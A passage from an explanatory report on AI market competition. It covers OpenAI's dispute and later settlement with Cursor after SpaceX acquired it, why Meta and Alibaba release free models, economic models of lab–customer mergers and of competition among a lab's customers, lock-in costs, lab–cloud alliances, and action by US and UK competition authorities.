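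OpenAI gave two reasons for its distrust. The first was that Twitter, now part of SpaceX, broke a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter. The second was that Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service, which OpenAI linked to a report about xAI using its data to train models. Musk replied that he "couldn't care less" and called OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, untrustworthy, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*.

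OpenAI's concern about copying was reasonable, because a competitor can train a cheaper model to imitate another model's answers, and a popular editor handles many of those answers. But OpenAI also sells its own coding tool, Codex, so withholding Astra from Cursor would have given developers a reason to switch to it. The public statements don't show how much each motive mattered.

*OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Cursor could have managed without OpenAI more easily than most middlemen because it already offered Grok 4.5 on every plan. Developers could also have connected their own OpenAI accounts and paid standard prices.

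In November, OpenAI extended the deadline. On 2 December, OpenAI and SpaceX announced a new agreement. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it includes stronger protections governing how SpaceX can use OpenAI's models and their outputs. The editor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI evidently preferred selling through a competitor under tighter rules to losing the sales.

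In a similar dispute, Anthropic cut off access to its models for Windsurf, another code editor, while Windsurf was in talks about a sale. A middleman therefore has to worry about who might buy it as well as what its supplier charges.

### Companies that give models away

Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, so it gives up much less than OpenAI would by making a model free. In October 2026 it released Muse Wonder, a closed frontier model, and three days later it published the weights of Muse Spark Open. Patience notes that Meta makes no money directly from either and has no cloud business or enterprise sales force to sell them through.

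A company in Meta's position should give a model away if

gain to its other businesses > sales it gives up

Meta's sales from its free models are small, because other companies would probably do most of the selling. Meta could still gain from outside developers who improve the models, or from cheaper AI tools for making advertisements. Free models also hold down the prices that OpenAI and Google can charge, which leaves them with less money to compete with Meta elsewhere.

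Meta's choices have varied too much for this to be a complete explanation. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta published the weights of its Llama models through 2025 but withheld those of the first Muse Spark, released in April 2026. Meta has kept Muse Wonder closed, which suggests that it still hopes to earn something from its best model.

Alibaba has a more direct way to profit from free models. It publishes the weights of its Qwen family and charges companies that want Alibaba to run the models for them. By August 2026, developers had published more than 150,000 adapted versions of Qwen on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI, which has no comparable business to rely on, publishes the weights of some smaller models but not those of its flagship models.

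### When a lab buys its customer

Xu and colleagues use a mathematical model to ask whether a merger like SpaceX's purchase of Cursor leads to more work on adapting AI models to users' needs. An established lab supplies a model to one application company for two periods. In the second period a new lab offers an alternative at a low fee. The application company earns a fixed amount per use, pays the lab a fee per use, and chooses how much effort to put into adapting the model:

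effort = (1 + openness) × (revenue per use − fee) / (2 × cost of adapting)

Openness here means how much information and tooling the lab publishes to make adaptation easier. More adaptation makes the application better, and people use it more.

A merger removes the fee, which immediately raises effort. With revenue of $5 per use, a fee of $2.50, openness of 1.5 and a cost of 1, the separate company chooses an effort of 3.1 and the merged company chooses 6.3. But in Xu and colleagues' main case, the merged company must keep using its own model, even if the new lab's model would be easier to adapt.

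The result depends on how much the company learns about its first model by using it. The table applies the paper's equations to one of its examples, with a low fee of $0.50. Each pair of numbers gives effort in the first and second periods, and the users' gain covers both periods.

| Strength of learning | Effort, separate | Effort, merged | Users' gain, separate | Users' gain, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
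| 0.05 | 3.1, then 14.1 | 6.3, then 8.2 | 104 | 53 |
| 0.15 | 3.1, then 14.1 | 6.3, then 12.1 | 104 | 93 |
| 0.25 | 5.1, then 12.9 | 6.3, then 16.0 | 96 | 148 |

In the top two rows, the separate company switches to the new lab and does much more with that lab's model. The merger prevents this switch, so users are worse off. In the bottom row, the company would have stayed with the first lab anyway, so the merger removes a fee without depriving users of a better alternative.

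The model assumes that both labs' models are equally capable and that there is only one application company, which considers only the current period. SpaceX also hasn't tied Grok Build to Grok. Xu and colleagues find that a merger does less harm in a variation where the merged company can use the rival's model for part of its work. The December agreement therefore makes the purchase of Cursor look better for developers than the table suggests, at least while the agreement lasts.

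### When a lab's customers compete

Labs also have an interest in how their customers compete. Qian and colleagues model one lab that supplies two similar companies, such as two makers of legal assistants. The lab charges for training the model on each company's data and again for every use. The companies choose how much data to prepare, which determines the quality of their products, and then set their prices.

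When companies that sell legal assistants compete harder on price, their cheaper products attract more users and so need more inference from the lab. But each company also earns less from improving its product, so it buys less training. The lab then has to charge less for training to win some of that business back.

The table shows solutions to their equations for illustrative costs. In the "low" case, the cost of preparing data is 0.26 and the cost of training compute is 0.24. In the "high" case, both are 1.

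| What becomes more intense | Cost of training | Lab's profit | Each company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price competition | Low | −6% | +50% |
| Price competition | High | +28% | −10% |
| Quality competition | High | +13% | −10% |

Oddly, companies can earn more when they compete harder on price. When training is cheap, the lab cuts its charge for training almost to zero, and the companies save more on training than they lose through lower prices. When training is expensive, the companies do little of it anyway, and the lab gains more from the extra use.

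Qian and colleagues find that competition on quality between a lab's customers always raises the lab's profit and lowers the customers' profits, because each customer has to buy more training to keep up with the other. A lab should therefore want its customers to compete over whose assistant is best. It also has reason to publish rankings and sell customisation, even if the customers as a group would be better off spending less.

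Companies in this economic model can't switch to another lab, so it probably exaggerates a lab's power over a code editor that offers models from several labs. It better fits a company that has already trained one lab's model on its own data and would find it expensive to start again.

### What customers gain and lose

Customers can benefit a great deal when one lab builds the whole product. An agent works better if the same company can change the model, the tools and the memory together, and the customer has one supplier to call when something breaks. But the lab may raise its price once switching to a competitor has become expensive for the customer.

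Suppose a lab's workplace agent is worth $10 a month more per employee than a rival's, and both charge the same at first. After two years, switching to the rival would cost a customer $480 per employee in retraining and rebuilt workflows, or $20 a month spread over the next two years. The lab could then charge up to $30 a month more per employee than the rival, $10 for the better product and $20 because of the switching cost.

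The customer gains $240 per employee in the first two years. It then loses $20 per employee each month compared with having chosen the rival at the start, so the early gain is gone after another twelve months. If the customer can export enough of its work to halve the cost of leaving, the monthly loss falls to $10 and the gain takes two years to disappear.

Labs that expect to lock customers in may compete harder to sign them up, for example with cheap subscriptions or free help from engineers. These offers give customers some of the later profit in advance. But a company that signs up after the offers end pays the higher price without having benefited from them.

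Less competition could also mean fewer independent applications. A start-up has little reason to spend two years building a tool for accountants if it expects its supplier to copy the tool or withdraw the model. This is the hold-up problem again, but this time the lab takes the return on the start-up's work. The effect is hard to measure because nobody can count the products that start-ups decided not to build.

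Publishing more about models is one possible remedy, but Xu and colleagues show that a rule requiring it can backfire. A lab that expects to keep a customer may charge a low fee at first so that the customer learns its model. If the rule makes switching too easy, the lab gives up on keeping the customer and charges the high fee from the start. In the bottom row of the merger table, such a rule would cut first-period effort from 5.1 to 3.1 and raise second-period effort from 12.9 to 14.1. Society still gains in that example, but it would lose if learning were slightly stronger.

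The danger can disappear when customers can apply what they have learned to a rival's model. That supports rules that let customers export memory, test results and workflows, which would help them leave without requiring the lab to publish its model.

### Alliances between labs and clouds

Narayanan and Kapur worry mostly about lock-in to a lab's applications. They write that Kshirsagar is more concerned about alliances between labs and cloud providers, such as Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic. A cloud provider already holds a customer's data and long-term contract. If it also has the only convenient version of the best model, the customer has to weigh the cost of moving everything before changing labs.

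The alliances became less exclusive in 2026, when Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models. In return, Microsoft no longer has to give OpenAI 20% of what it earns from selling them on Azure. The Information reported that Microsoft executives had worried an OpenAI agent on AWS would break the earlier contract. Customers can now buy either lab's models from more than one cloud.

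That weakens Kshirsagar's concern about customers having to choose a cloud provider to get one model. The concern about a few companies sharing the market remains, because Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic while competing with it, and Amazon has also agreed to invest in OpenAI. A cloud provider with a stake in two leading labs has less to gain from a price war between them.

### What competition authorities have done

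American and British authorities have looked closely at these alliances. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a staff study of AI partnerships, including Microsoft's with OpenAI. Xu and colleagues note that the study found wide differences in ownership, revenue sharing, control and exclusivity. Partnerships that look alike in the press can therefore affect competition very differently.

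Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in March 2025 that it couldn't investigate Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but hadn't gained control. In July 2025 it concluded that technical barriers and charges for moving data made it hard for customers to switch cloud providers.

European rules already help customers move between cloud providers, but the Cursor dispute exposed a gap in them, as Constantin reported in August 2026. The rules don't protect customers whose supplier stops serving them, and a small application company may need that protection more than help with switching. A minimum notice period would be a modest safeguard, and OpenAI's contract with Cursor already included about eleven weeks' notice.

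The FTC has also acted against companies that exaggerate what their AI products can do, such as DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer". Qian and colleagues treat such action as a way to strengthen competition on quality, which always benefits consumers in their model. By the same reasoning, this competition also benefits the lab that supplies the AI models.

Narayanan and Kapur argued in August 2026 that the FTC and CMA were still concentrating on chips, clouds and models, and paying too little attention to applications. Regulators have good reason to act early, because a rule on exporting an agent's memory is much easier to apply before thousands of companies depend on one format. But useful rules are hard to write for products that change every few months, and most customers can still leave fairly cheaply. Requiring labs to tell business customers what they can export, and in what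 form, would cost little and would let customers see the risk of lock-in before they sign.
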